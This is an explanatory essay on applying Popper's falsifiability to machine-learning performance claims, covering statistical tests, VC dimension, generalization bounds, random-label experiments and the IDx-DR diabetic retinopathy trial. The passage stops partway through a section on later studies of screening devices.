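# Falsifiability in testing machine-learning models: turning performance claims into hypotheses that a test can refute

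## What does it mean for a claim about a model to be falsifiable?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this property in the 1930s as a way to distinguish the statements of empirical science from other statements. Falsifiability matters for machine learning because people who build and sell models often claim that a model is accurate, treats men and women alike, or keeps working in bad light. A test could show some of these claims to be wrong, but others are worded so loosely that no result could count against them.

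### Models, test data and scores

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a person. Suppose a company wants a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to label photographs of moles "melanoma" or "benign". The company gathers photographs of moles that a laboratory has already examined. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels agree with the laboratory's on as many photographs as possible. These photographs are the training set, and the program with its numbers fixed is a trained model.

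A model's agreement with the labels on its training photographs is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones, because the training procedure may have fitted incidental features of those photographs, such as the lighting in one clinic. Developers therefore keep some photographs out of training, as a held-out test set, and run the finished model on them. They summarize the results as a number, called a metric. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of cases the model labels correctly, and developers commonly report one average over the whole test set, such as 94%.

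That 94% is the model's accuracy on one particular set of photographs. A dermatologist considering buying the software wants a performance claim, which states how well the fixed, trained model does its task, for whom and under what conditions. The average does not supply one. If patients aged 65 or over make up a tenth of the test set, a model that correctly labels 97% of the younger patients' moles but only 67% of the older patients' still averages 94%.

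The company might print in its brochure either "The classifier performs well across diverse patients" or "Among patients aged 65 or over at the clinics that use it, the classifier labels at least 90% of moles correctly." If a hospital then found 67% accuracy in a large sample of its older patients, that would be evidence against the 90% claim. The company could still defend the "performs well" claim by replying that 67% is good for such difficult cases, that "diverse" referred to skin tone and not to age, or that "across" meant on average. Perhaps even this claim would be refuted if the classifier got every mole wrong, but with any less extreme result, the company can decide what it meant after seeing the result.

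### Popper's logic

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), Popper argued that we should ask whether experience could refute a theory, because experience can never prove it. Scientific laws are universal statements, such as "all ravens are black", while observations yield only singular statements, such as "this raven is black". No number of black ravens can prove the law, because the next raven may be white. But if we observe one white raven, it follows deductively that not all ravens are black.

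In Popper's formal definition, a theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one basic statement, his term for any conceivable singular statement of fact. The basic statements that contradict a theory are its potential falsifiers. Popper wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". "It will rain here tomorrow" has potential falsifiers, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has none and conveys nothing about the weather.

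He made the remark precise by defining a statement's empirical content as the class of its potential falsifiers. Two statements can then be compared when one's class contains the other's. "The classifier never misses a melanoma" forbids every miss that "the classifier never misses a melanoma wider than six millimetres" forbids, and other misses too, so it is both easier to refute and more informative. "Never misses a melanoma in men" and "never misses a wide melanoma" can't be ranked this way, because each forbids cases that the other allows. On this account, vague wording makes a claim harder to refute only by making it less informative.

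Claims that something exists have the opposite logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, since failing to find one in a particular place leaves all the other places. Likewise, failures at fifty clinics would not refute the claim "There are clinics where this classifier beats dermatologists", because the classifier might still beat them at another clinic.

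A report that contradicts a theory does not by itself refute it. Popper held that unrepeatable events have no significance for science, and that scientists should give up a theory only when they find a reproducible effect that conflicts with it. Others must be able to test the effect, though they need not always have repeated it. His example was a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, which anyone could in principle go and look for. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, object that he never spelled out what makes an effect reproducible. Reproducing an effect is often easy with a trained model, because anyone who has the file can feed it the same photograph again. But other parts of the set-up, such as the laboratory's diagnosis, may still be at fault, a difficulty philosophers call the Duhem–Quine thesis.

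Popper called a theory corroborated if serious attempts to refute it had failed. He insisted that corroboration describes how the theory has stood up to tests so far, not the probability that it is true. It depends on the severity of the tests rather than the number of favourable cases, and a precise hypothesis can be tested more severely. Popper judged the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron to be better corroborated than the hypothesis that all crows are black, although far fewer observations support Millikan's value. By the same reasoning, a hundred photographs of elderly patients at a clinic with different cameras may do more to corroborate a claim about the mole classifier than another thousand from the clinic that supplied the training set.

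### A property of statements and a way of working

Falsifiability is a property of a statement, while falsificationism is a method of proposing claims that could easily fail, trying hard to refute them, and not explaining away the failures. Either can exist without the other. The company's 90% claim is falsifiable even if the company never tests it. If the company has promised only that the classifier "performs well", a hospital can search hard for the classifier's faults and learn a good deal about it, but it can't refute the company's claim.

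Falsifiability alone does not make a claim scientific. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) notes that Popper counted astrology as falsifiable. In her reading, it is unscientific to keep defending a theory after it has failed, and she suggests asking whether an inquiry is scientific rather than whether a theory is.

Popper had conceded much of this. Anyone determined to save a theory can add an assumption, change a definition or cast doubt on the experimenter, and logic alone forbids none of these moves. He concluded that analysing a theory's wording cannot settle whether it is open to refutation, because that also depends on how its defenders treat it. He therefore proposed rules for the defenders. For instance, they may change a definition, but they must then examine the altered theory as if it were new. So if the mole classifier does badly with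 older patients, the company may restrict its claim to patients under 65, but this new claim needs a new test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes a later and blunter version of the requirement, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". A performance claim therefore needs a refutation condition, which is the result, stated before testing, that would make the claimant give up the claim.

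### Why "90% accurate" needs an agreed rule

"The classifier never misses a melanoma" is a universal statement, so by Popper's logic one confirmed miss refutes it. One wrong label does not contradict the claim that the classifier is right 90% of the time, since that claim allows for one error in ten. Even ten wrong labels in a row do not contradict it, because a classifier that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors has a one in ten billion chance of getting ten straight cases wrong. A complete count would show whether the claim is true for a closed group, such as everyone the clinics saw last year, but the company is also making the claim about future patients.

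Popper recognised that statements of probability threatened his whole account of falsifiability. Suppose someone estimates that a coin will land heads half the time, and it then lands heads many times in a row. In practice everyone will drop the estimate, but the run doesn't logically contradict it, because a long run of heads is only improbable and is to be expected over enough tosses. Popper wrote that probability hypotheses, taken strictly, "do not rule out anything observable". Yet physicists used them with great success and knew when to abandon one.

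Popper's answer was that such statements become falsifiable by decision. Scientists adopt a rule that treats extremely improbable deviations as forbidden if they can reproduce them. The rule allows that the molecules of a gas might by chance crowd into one part of their container for a moment, but it excludes a systematic deviation that people can bring about at will. Popper did not fix a general threshold for "extremely improbable". In a later note he wrote that one of the main problems of mathematical statistics is how close an approximation has to be.

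Most performance claims about models are statements about rates, which makes them probabilistic hypotheses. Buchholz and Raidl observe that Popper's idea of falsification "does not directly extend to probabilistic hypotheses", and extending it requires a rejection rule. The sentence about patients aged 65 or over is therefore better than the one about diverse patients, but it is still incomplete. It names a group, a metric and a threshold, but doesn't specify how many errors, among how many patients, would refute it.

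### Null hypotheses, errors and power

Statisticians were working out such rules in the same years. According to Mayo, Popper based his early rules for rejecting statistical hypotheses on Ronald Fisher's significance tests, though he seldom cited Fisher. Neither Popper nor his follower Imre Lakatos explicitly used Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's rival theory, from which most of the terms used below come.

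A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement assumed to be true unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. In the Neyman–Pearson theory, an alternative hypothesis covers the remaining possibilities. For the mole classifier, the null hypothesis is the company's claim that accuracy among patients aged 65 or over is at least 90%, and the alternative is that accuracy is lower. The hospital and the company agree in advance that 16 or more wrong labels out of 100 will refute the claim. The hospital then picks 100 such patients at random and photographs one mole on each.

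The line is at 16 rather than 11 because of luck. A classifier that is right exactly 90% of the time makes 11 or more errors in about 42% of such samples, and a rule that rejected it that often would be useless. It makes 16 or more in only about 4%. Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a type I error. Keeping one that is false is a type II error, and how often that happens depends on how false it is. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, for example when the classifier's real accuracy is 80%. Here is how the 100-patient test compares with one on 20 patients that has nearly the same risk of a type I error:

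| Patients | Errors that refute the claim | Chance of refutation if true accuracy is 90% | If it is 85% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 17% | 37% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 43% | 87% |

The last two columns give the test's power. With 20 patients, the test fails to refute the claim almost two-thirds of the time if the classifier's true accuracy is only 80%. Even with 100 patients, it misses a shortfall of five percentage points more than half the time.

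The claim does not have to be the null hypothesis. A cautious hospital might instead assume that accuracy is 90% or lower and require the company to refute that. If the hospital accepts at most a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the claim, the classifier can make no more than 4 errors in 100 cases. A small sample then protects the patients rather than the company, because too little data leaves the hospital's assumption in place.

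### Severe tests

Suppose the hospital runs the 20-patient test and counts three errors. The claim passes the test, but it probably would have passed even if the classifier were much worse than the company promised.

Popper asked for severe tests but, in Mayo's view, never defined severity adequately. By her definition, a claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the claim would very probably have done less well if it were false. Severity is similar to power, and the reviewer of an earlier book of Mayo's admits in The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* to having once confused the two. Power depends on the rule and a stated alternative, so the hospital can calculate it before the first patient arrives. Severity also depends on the actual result and the exact claim that someone wants to base on it.

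Mayo's definition also covers failures that no sample-size calculation would reveal. More than 100 patients enrolled in clinical trials that ran at Duke University between 2007 and 2010 and used a model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins to predict how each patient would respond to different chemotherapies. The developers had checked the model by cross-validation, which scores a model on data kept out of its training. But according to a student who raised the alarm, they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the training and test data apart, the model did no better than chance at predicting which treatment would work. The claim that the model could predict this was falsifiable, but the developers' own check had little chance of refuting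 it because they had thrown out the samples most likely to do so.

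## How has Popper's idea been applied to learned models?

Researchers have applied falsifiability to machine learning at three points. Before training, they ask whether any data could rule out every model in the set a developer is choosing from. During training, they treat each adjustment of the model as a refutation of the previous version. After training, they test claims about the finished model, and only these are performance claims. The three uses are easy to confuse, but a claim about a model can be falsifiable even if the model comes from a set that counts as unfalsifiable.

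### The class of models

Before training, a developer decides what kind of classifier to look for. Suppose the mole program used only a mole's width and labelled every mole wider than some threshold "melanoma". Training would then mean choosing the threshold. The set of all such classifiers, one for each possible threshold, is a model class.

A developer who expects this class to work perfectly assumes that some threshold separates melanomas from benign moles. Two moles can be enough to refute this assumption, although claims that something exists are usually hard to refute. If a 4-millimetre mole is a melanoma and a 7-millimetre mole is benign, every threshold misclassifies at least one of them, because any threshold low enough to flag the first also flags the second.

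A richer class is harder to refute. Suppose the program instead labels a mole "melanoma" when its width lies between a lower and an upper limit. Limits of 3 and 5 millimetres fit the labels of the two moles above, and for any two moles of different widths, some pair of limits fits whatever labels they have. Refuting this class takes three moles. If the narrowest and the widest are melanomas and the middle one is benign, no pair of limits includes the outer two and excludes the middle one.

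The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned this observation into a measure. A model class shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. Both classes rule out most labellings once there are more than a few cases. Of the 1,024 ways to label ten moles of different widths, thresholds can produce 11 and intervals 56.

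### Popper's dimension and the VC dimension

Popper had proposed a similar measure in 1934. He defined the "dimension" of a theory as the number *d* such that no *d* observations could refute the theory, but some set of *d* + 1 could. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) compared the two measures in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* and found that they differ.

The VC dimension and Popper's dimension agree for thresholds and intervals but not for straight lines. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can shatter in at least one arrangement, whereas Popper's is the largest number that it can shatter in every arrangement. Suppose the program plots each mole on a chart of width against darkness and draws a line with melanomas on one side. If three moles form a triangle, some line fits them whatever their labels, but no arrangement of four moles allows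 this, so the VC dimension is 3. If three moles lie exactly in a row and are labelled melanoma, benign, melanoma, no line fits them, so Popper's dimension is 2. With ten measurements instead of two, the VC dimension would rise to 11 and Popper's would still be 2.

Popper gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, although three positions in a straight line would strictly refute it. One could reply in his defense that nobody measures precisely enough to find three points exactly in line, but Corfield and colleagues doubt that he had thought this through. He also treated the number of adjustable parameters in a family of curves as a guide to how falsifiable it is, but that number can be a very poor guide. A classifier that labels points by whether a sine wave is above or below zero has one adjustable parameter, the wave's frequency. Yet for any number of suitably placed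 points and any labels on them, some frequency will fit, so the classifier's VC dimension is infinite.

Their more charitable reading is that Popper was working on a different problem. His scientist goes looking for the three points in a row. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that includes the VC dimension, mostly deals with data that nobody chose, and studies how well a classifier that fits them will do on more data of the same kind. The two accounts also differ on the effect of widening a domain. For Popper, a claim about more cases is easier to refute, but letting a model class apply to more cases can raise its VC dimension but never lower it, because there are more sets that it might shatter.

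### What a falsifiable class guarantees

Popper never explained why anyone should rely on the predictions of a theory that has survived its tests. Corfield and colleagues suggest that statistical learning theory could have filled this gap, and Balduzzi (2011), in *Falsification and future performance*, worked out a version of the link. Balduzzi treats a model class as a theory and each possible labelling of the training cases as a hypothesis about them. The theory falsifies every hypothesis that none of its models can fit. With this vocabulary, a standard theorem becomes a statement about falsification:

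error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + 2.04 × √(log₂ *N* / *n*) + 0.83 × √((1 − log₂ *δ*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training cases, *N* is the number of different labellings of those cases that the class can produce, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The more hypotheses the class falsifies, the smaller *N* is, and the closer the error on new cases must be to the error on the training cases.

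For thresholds and 10,000 moles of different widths, *N* is 10,001. With *δ* at 5%, the last two terms add up to about 0.09, so the chosen threshold's error rate will probably be at most 9 percentage points higher on new moles than on the training moles. With only 100 moles, the margin is 72 points, which is too wide to be useful. If the class can produce every possible labelling, *N* is 2 to the power *n* and the middle term is 2.04 however many moles there are. The inequality then guarantees nothing, because no error rate can exceed 1. Balduzzi concludes, in line with Popper, that a theory that "explains everything" has no guarantee of future performance, however well it fits the data.

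The theorem assumes that the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same fixed distribution, and that the same fixed process labels them all. It does not cover a clinic with different cameras or a laboratory that changes its criteria for melanoma.

*Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable* (Balduzzi, 2014) generalizes the result. Balduzzi calls a theory falsifiable if the share of hypotheses it rules out, suitably counted, approaches 100% as the data grow. A theory is learnable if some way of picking models from it predicts, in the long run, as well as the theory's best model in hindsight. Balduzzi proves that every falsifiable theory is learnable, even when an adversary chooses the cases one by one in response to earlier predictions. But a learnable theory can still predict poorly. If the best threshold on width mislabels 40% of moles, learnability means only that training can find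 a threshold with about the same error rate.

### Networks that can fit anything

In practice the company would probably use a neural network, which passes a photograph's pixel values through layers of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are called weights, and there may be millions of them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much such networks can fit. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with one picked at random. There was now nothing to learn, because an image's label had no connection with its content. They then trained the same networks in the same way as before. These are the results for a network with about 1.6 million weights:

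| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

The network fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reproduced 95% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

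The researchers trained the networks in both rows of the table without regularization, a group of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Regularization therefore doesn't explain the good result with true labels, and switching it on raised that accuracy only from 86% to 89%.

Networks that fit random labels this easily can presumably fit almost any labels, so *N* is close to its maximum and the guarantee is empty. By the VC dimension or Balduzzi's count, this class of networks is unfalsifiable, yet the network trained on true labels classified about 86% of new images correctly.

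This does not contradict the theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the theorems don't apply here, because the class is not sufficiently restricted. A restricted class is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of data, but a model from an unrestricted class may still do well on the particular data it is given.

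That leaves the networks' success unexplained. A popular answer is that many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and that training tends to end at a simple one, where "simple" may mean small weights, a smooth function, or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the older theorems were about the simplicity of a class of models, and that they know of no comparable theorem for a single model. How simple a model looks also depends on the language used to describe it. Some bounds do apply to individual models, but they give useful numbers only if the models that fit the data are ones the user rated as likely in advance, which is itself an assumption about the problem. Another suggestion is that photographs have a special statistical structure that these networks exploit well, which might explain their success with images but would leave success with other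 kinds of data unexplained. As of August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues considered the debate far from settled.

The random-label experiment shows buyers that a model with a perfect score on its training photographs has not passed a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a large network would probably have achieved that score even if the labels had been meaningless.

### Training as a process of falsification

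Buchholz and Raidl think the VC dimension is the wrong way to connect Popper to machine learning. They object that it leaves out how training picks one model from a class of models, tells us little about neural networks, and measures the simplicity of a class, while Popper was interested in the simplicity of single hypotheses. The last objection is doubtful. They discuss Popper's example of two hypotheses, that a law of nature has the form of a straight line and that it has the form of a parabola, and each of these covers a whole class of curves.

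Buchholz and Raidl start their own account from the steps of training. The developer first fixes the network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them, and gives the weights random values. Any setting of the weights is a complete rule for labelling photographs. They read such a rule as a huge set of universal statements of the form "any mole that looks like this is benign". An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then measures the rule's average error on the training set, calculates which small changes to the weights would reduce it most, and makes those changes. It repeats this until the error stops falling.

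Buchholz and Raidl compare this process with falsification as Lakatos revised it. Lakatos held that scientists reject a theory only once they have a better one, and that they do so while leaving some background knowledge unquestioned. In training, the architecture corresponds to the background knowledge, since it stays fixed throughout. The rule with the new weights is the rival theory, and it falsifies the old rule if and only if

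*R*(new rule) < *R*(old rule),

where *R* is the average error on the training set. Because *R* averages over all the training cases, a few mislabelled photographs will rarely decide the outcome. Buchholz and Raidl therefore regard the inequality as a precise version of Popper's reproducible effect.

Buchholz and Raidl read Popper as advising scientists to replace a rejected hypothesis with the simplest one that is compatible with the evidence. They compare this with stochastic gradient descent, which tends to arrive at small weights even though nobody has programmed it to. They count a network with small weights as simple because many of its connections have almost no effect on the result.

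They acknowledge that scientists collect new evidence and design experiments to expose a theory's weaknesses, while the algorithm automatically goes over the same fixed data repeatedly. They also acknowledge that the algorithm scores rules by their average accuracy, and that it is unclear what would make one setting of the weights a bolder hypothesis than another. They suggest that developers could learn from Popper by continually confronting a network with new and difficult data.

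The comparison is also imperfect because the inequality describes the general trend of training better than it describes each step. At each step, stochastic gradient descent usually estimates the error from a small random batch of training cases, then changes the weights without checking that the error on the whole training set has gone down. Sometimes that error goes up.

The algorithm also rejects a rule only when it finds a better one. A rule that classifies 99% of the training photographs correctly is "falsified" by one that classifies 99.1% correctly, while a rule that classifies 60% correctly is kept if the algorithm finds nothing better. This fits Lakatos's view that rejection needs a better rival, but nobody has stated a result that would make the developer give up the final rule.

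A more serious difficulty is that the networks in the random-label experiment went through the same process. The algorithm discarded one rule after another in favour of rules with lower error, yet the final rule was useless on new images. Surviving this kind of falsification therefore can't count as corroboration. The algorithm uses the training photographs both to construct the rule and to judge it, so we should expect a good fit whether or not the rule works on new images.

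The appeal to simplicity is weak too. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection applies to it, since calling small weights "simple" does not show that they lead to better predictions. Popper valued simple hypotheses because they rule out more and are easier to test. But a network with small weights has no more potential falsifiers than one with large weights, because each gives every photograph one label and rules out the others.

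Reizinger (2023) focuses more on what developers could change. In *The Falsificationist View of Machine Learning*, published in the journal *Információs Társadalom*, Reizinger interprets machine learning within Popper's theory of knowledge and argues that this interpretation can make models more robust. The robustness comes from restricting the set of hypotheses, but the approach also requires accepting unambiguous decisions where the evidence is uncertain.

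### Claims about a finished model

When training ends, the weights stop changing, so the hospital can treat the classifier as a fixed object with properties to discover. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Context-Aware Testing*. They test a fixed, trained model as a black box, examining its inputs and outputs but not how it works or where it came from.

In an appendix, they trace what they call hypothesis-driven testing to Popper's principle of falsifiability. The tester starts with specific, testable hypotheses, then checks them against data. These hypotheses concern the model's performance under various conditions, its fairness and its robustness. They come from theory, knowledge of the field and the model's intended application. For the mole classifier, a tester might know that older patients' skin tends to have more blemishes that resemble melanomas, and that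 some of the clinics have poor lighting. Each fact suggests a hypothesis about the classifier that a test could refute.

Rauba and colleagues contrast this with relying on one average score and with automatically searching every possible subgroup, which is likely to turn up some bad results by chance. Their appendix gives no guidance on how to word a claim or what result should refute it. Most of the paper is about SMART, a system in which a language model proposes likely failures and the software checks them against data. The hypotheses that SMART tests are therefore predictions of failure, such as "the model underperforms on elderly patients", whereas the claims in a company's brochure are predictions of success. Data can count against either kind of prediction, but refuting a predicted failure is good news for the company.

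None of this depends on the class the model came from. A class of networks is unfalsifiable if, whatever the training labels, some network in the class fits them. Some networks in the class label a given mole "melanoma" and others label it "benign", so the class makes no prediction about that mole. But the company sells one network with fixed weights, which gives the mole one label, and the laboratory may find that label is wrong.

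The random-label experiment illustrates this. The two networks in the table have the same architecture and the same perfect score on their training images, and they belong to the same "unfalsifiable" class. The claim "This network labels at least 80% of new images correctly" survives for the network trained on true labels, which scored 86% on new images, and fails for the one trained on random labels, which scored 10%.

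The inequality that Balduzzi used shows why the class no longer matters when the hospital tests one finished classifier on moles that played no part in its training or selection. The class under test then has a single member, which produces one labelling of the test moles, so *N* is 1, log₂ *N* is 0 and the middle term is zero. With 1,000 test moles and *δ* at 5%, the classifier's true error rate is probably no more than about 6 percentage points above the measured rate. This holds for anything from a threshold on width to a network with a billion weights, provided that the test moles are a random sample of the moles it will be used on.

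The test moles must be new. If the company tries 500 classifiers on the same 1,000 moles and sells the one with the best score, *N* may be as high as 500, which would widen the margin from 6 points to about 25. Choosing a model by its test score is much like training on the test set, so the problem of rich classes returns.

Conversely, a model from a highly falsifiable class can come with a performance claim that no test can refute. A threshold on mole width belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 1, which is about as falsifiable as a class can be. But if the company's brochure says only that this threshold "performs well across diverse patients", the hospital can't refute that claim.

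## How is a performance claim turned into a hypothesis that a test could refute?

To replace "performs well across diverse patients" with a claim that a hospital could refute, the company has to decide what the classifier is for, which patients it will examine, how to score it, which version to test and what result would count as failure. Each decision depends on the ones before it, and the company should make all of them before anyone sees a result.

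### From intended use to refutation condition

The intended use is the task, users, population and conditions for which the developer offers the model. The mole classifier could help family doctors decide which patients to send to a dermatologist, or help dermatologists decide which moles to remove. Dermatologists mostly see moles that have already worried another doctor, so even the benign ones tend to look suspicious. A classifier that works well for family doctors may therefore work badly for dermatologists. If the company never specifies the intended use, it can dismiss any bad result as coming from the wrong kind of clinic. Suppose it chooses use by family doctors.

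That choice largely settles the population and the conditions. The test should include adults who consult a family doctor about a mole, and a nurse should take the photographs with the clinic's own camera. A company that skips this step will probably test on whatever photographs it already has. The company must also decide how to count photographs that the software can't read, because if it drops them, the score covers only the easier cases.

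The intended use also determines how serious each error is. A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm causes some worry and a visit to a dermatologist. Accuracy gives the two errors equal weight. If 20 in every 1,000 of these patients have a melanoma, a program that labelled every mole "benign" would be 98% accurate and miss all 20 melanomas. The company therefore needs two metrics: sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of benign moles that it clears. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the classifier would miss 2 of the 20 melanomas and send 196 of the 980 healthy patients to a dermatologist unnecessarily.

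Someone has to judge whether that trade is acceptable, because no test can show it. They have to do so before the test, since afterwards it is tempting to choose whatever threshold the classifier happened to reach. It helps to have a comparator. Catching 90% of melanomas looks good if family doctors working alone catch 70%, but poor if dermatologists catch 98% from the same photographs. The comparison is fair only if the classifier and the doctors assess the same patients and are scored against the same reference standard, which is the procedure used to establish what each case really is (here, the laboratory's diagnosis).

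Next, the company must fix the version. If it retrains the classifier every month, it can answer a failure in March by pointing to the April version, and a pass in March says little about what customers are using in June. Only then can it write the refutation condition. The whole claim might read:

> Version 3.1 flags at least 90% of melanomas and clears at least 80% of benign moles. This claim covers adults who consult a family doctor about a mole, when a nurse photographs the mole with the clinic's camera and a laboratory makes the diagnosis. We will withdraw the claim if, at ten clinics that supplied no training photographs, version 3.1 misses 28 or more of 200 melanomas or flags 222 or more of 1,000 benign moles. An unreadable photograph counts as an error.

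A classifier that only just meets one of these promises has less than a 5% chance of failing that part of the test through bad luck. The last step is to deposit the claim and the test plan in a public registry that dates them. Without that record, a reader can't rule out that the company picked its threshold after seeing the data, or ran the test four times and published the best result.

### A formal template

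A more general version of this scheme comes from Vranješ, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical Machine Learning Research*. They sort everything in an experiment into independent variables *X*, which the researcher varies, control variables *C*, which the researcher holds fixed, and dependent variables *Y*, which the researcher measures. A hypothesis is a statement about how these are related:

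H₀: φ(*X*, *C*, *Y*) = 0

Hₐ: φ(*X*, *C*, *Y*) ≠ 0

H₀ is the null hypothesis, Hₐ is the alternative, and φ stands for whatever function expresses the relationship. Their example is a program that detects anomalies. The researcher varies training settings such as the learning rate, keeps the architecture fixed, and measures how many anomalies the program finds. They require a hypothesis to be specific and falsifiable.

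Their example concerns a method for building models, so it needs some changes to fit a finished model. The mole classifier's weights are now fixed, so they belong in *C*, along with the camera and the reference standard. *X* might be the clinic or the patient's age group, and *Y* might be the rate of each kind of error.

The template leaves the choice of φ open, and researchers often choose a difference. Suppose φ is the new classifier's sensitivity minus the old one's, so that the null hypothesis is "no difference". Rejecting it shows only that the two differ. With enough patients, 61% against 60% would do, although neither classifier would be fit for use. Failing to reject it may only mean that the test had too few patients. Vranješ and colleagues also allow hypotheses that compare a metric with a predefined threshold, and a claim of fitness for use needs one. If *s* is the classifier's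 true sensitivity, the company's promise fits the template as

φ = max(0, 0.90 − *s*),

which is zero exactly when *s* is at least 90%. The null hypothesis is then the promise itself. A cautious hospital that makes the company refute the opposite would use max(0, *s* − 0.90) instead. In both cases the 0.90 has to come from the intended use and the costs of error.

Vranješ and colleagues reviewed 100 papers from the 2023 meeting of IJCAI, a large AI conference. They describe the selection as random, although most of it was the first 75 papers of the main track. They list eleven methods that several of the experimental papers mentioned, including comparison with existing algorithms, repeated runs, confidence intervals and statistical tests. No paper used all eleven. They did not count how many papers used each method, because researchers may do things they don't write down, so the survey cannot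 show how common each one is. The list omits stating a falsifiable hypothesis, which is the first item on the 16-point checklist they recommend.

### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can often prevent blindness if they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. The company IDx therefore built IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office and reports, without a specialist's review, whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the test that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize it.

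The researchers based the trial's design on the intended use. They recruited adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care practices across the United States. Existing staff at each practice, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the company, which was paying for the trial, access to the software and the results until the data were final.

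For the reference standard, certified photographers took more detailed pictures of the same eyes with a different camera. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures without knowing what IDx-DR had reported.

The trial's two null hypotheses were that the device's sensitivity was below 75% and that its specificity was below 77.5%. The trial would succeed only if the data refuted both, each with at most a 2.5% risk of a type I error. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a panel process led by the FDA had settled on 80% for both metrics, and that the trial's designers then subtracted 5 percentage points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity to set the thresholds.

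Of 900 people who enrolled in 2017, 819 had both a result from IDx-DR and a grade from the expert readers. Among them, 198 had more than mild retinopathy and 621 did not.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | below 75% | below 77.5% |
| Value assumed in planning the trial | 85% | 82.5% |
| Correct results | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

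A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals lie entirely above the values in the null hypotheses, so the data refuted both hypotheses. The device could have failed, because it needed to detect about 161 of the 198 affected patients to refute a sensitivity below 75%.

The estimates differ slightly from the raw counts because the researchers calculated them with a statistical model they had specified in advance. The model corrected the specificity estimate for a change in recruitment. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of retinopathy. The protocol allowed this change, and the statistician who decided on it had not seen any of the device's results.

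The paper's summary overstates the sensitivity result by reporting that the device beat an endpoint of 85%. That figure was the value assumed in planning, and the interval extends down to 81.8%, so the data don't rule out a true sensitivity of 83%. Refuting "below 85%" at the same standard would have required the device to detect about 179 of the 198 patients. The stronger claim does hold for specificity, because the whole interval lies above 82.5%.

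Abràmoff and colleagues also dealt with the patients missing from the analysis. Forty had no grade from the expert readers. Even if IDx-DR had been wrong about all forty, its estimated sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%. Another 33 had a grade, but IDx-DR rejected their photographs as too poor to use, and ten of these patients had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the raw sensitivity from 87% to 83%, which would still have refuted the null hypothesis.

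The conditions of the test mattered. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory on a standard set of images. The researchers attribute the trial's lower figure partly to the novice photographers and partly to the stricter reference standard, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR's photographs. The comparator matters too. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists who examined patients directly had caught between 33% and 73% of cases.

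In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial had tested almost the same claim.

### What later studies found

In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024) compared an autonomous screening device's results for 1,141 patients at an eye hospital in Lausanne with the judgement of two retinal specialists. The device graded retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate or severe. It missed no disease, but the specialists confirmed only 1 of its 74 "moderate" results and none of its 28 "severe" ones.

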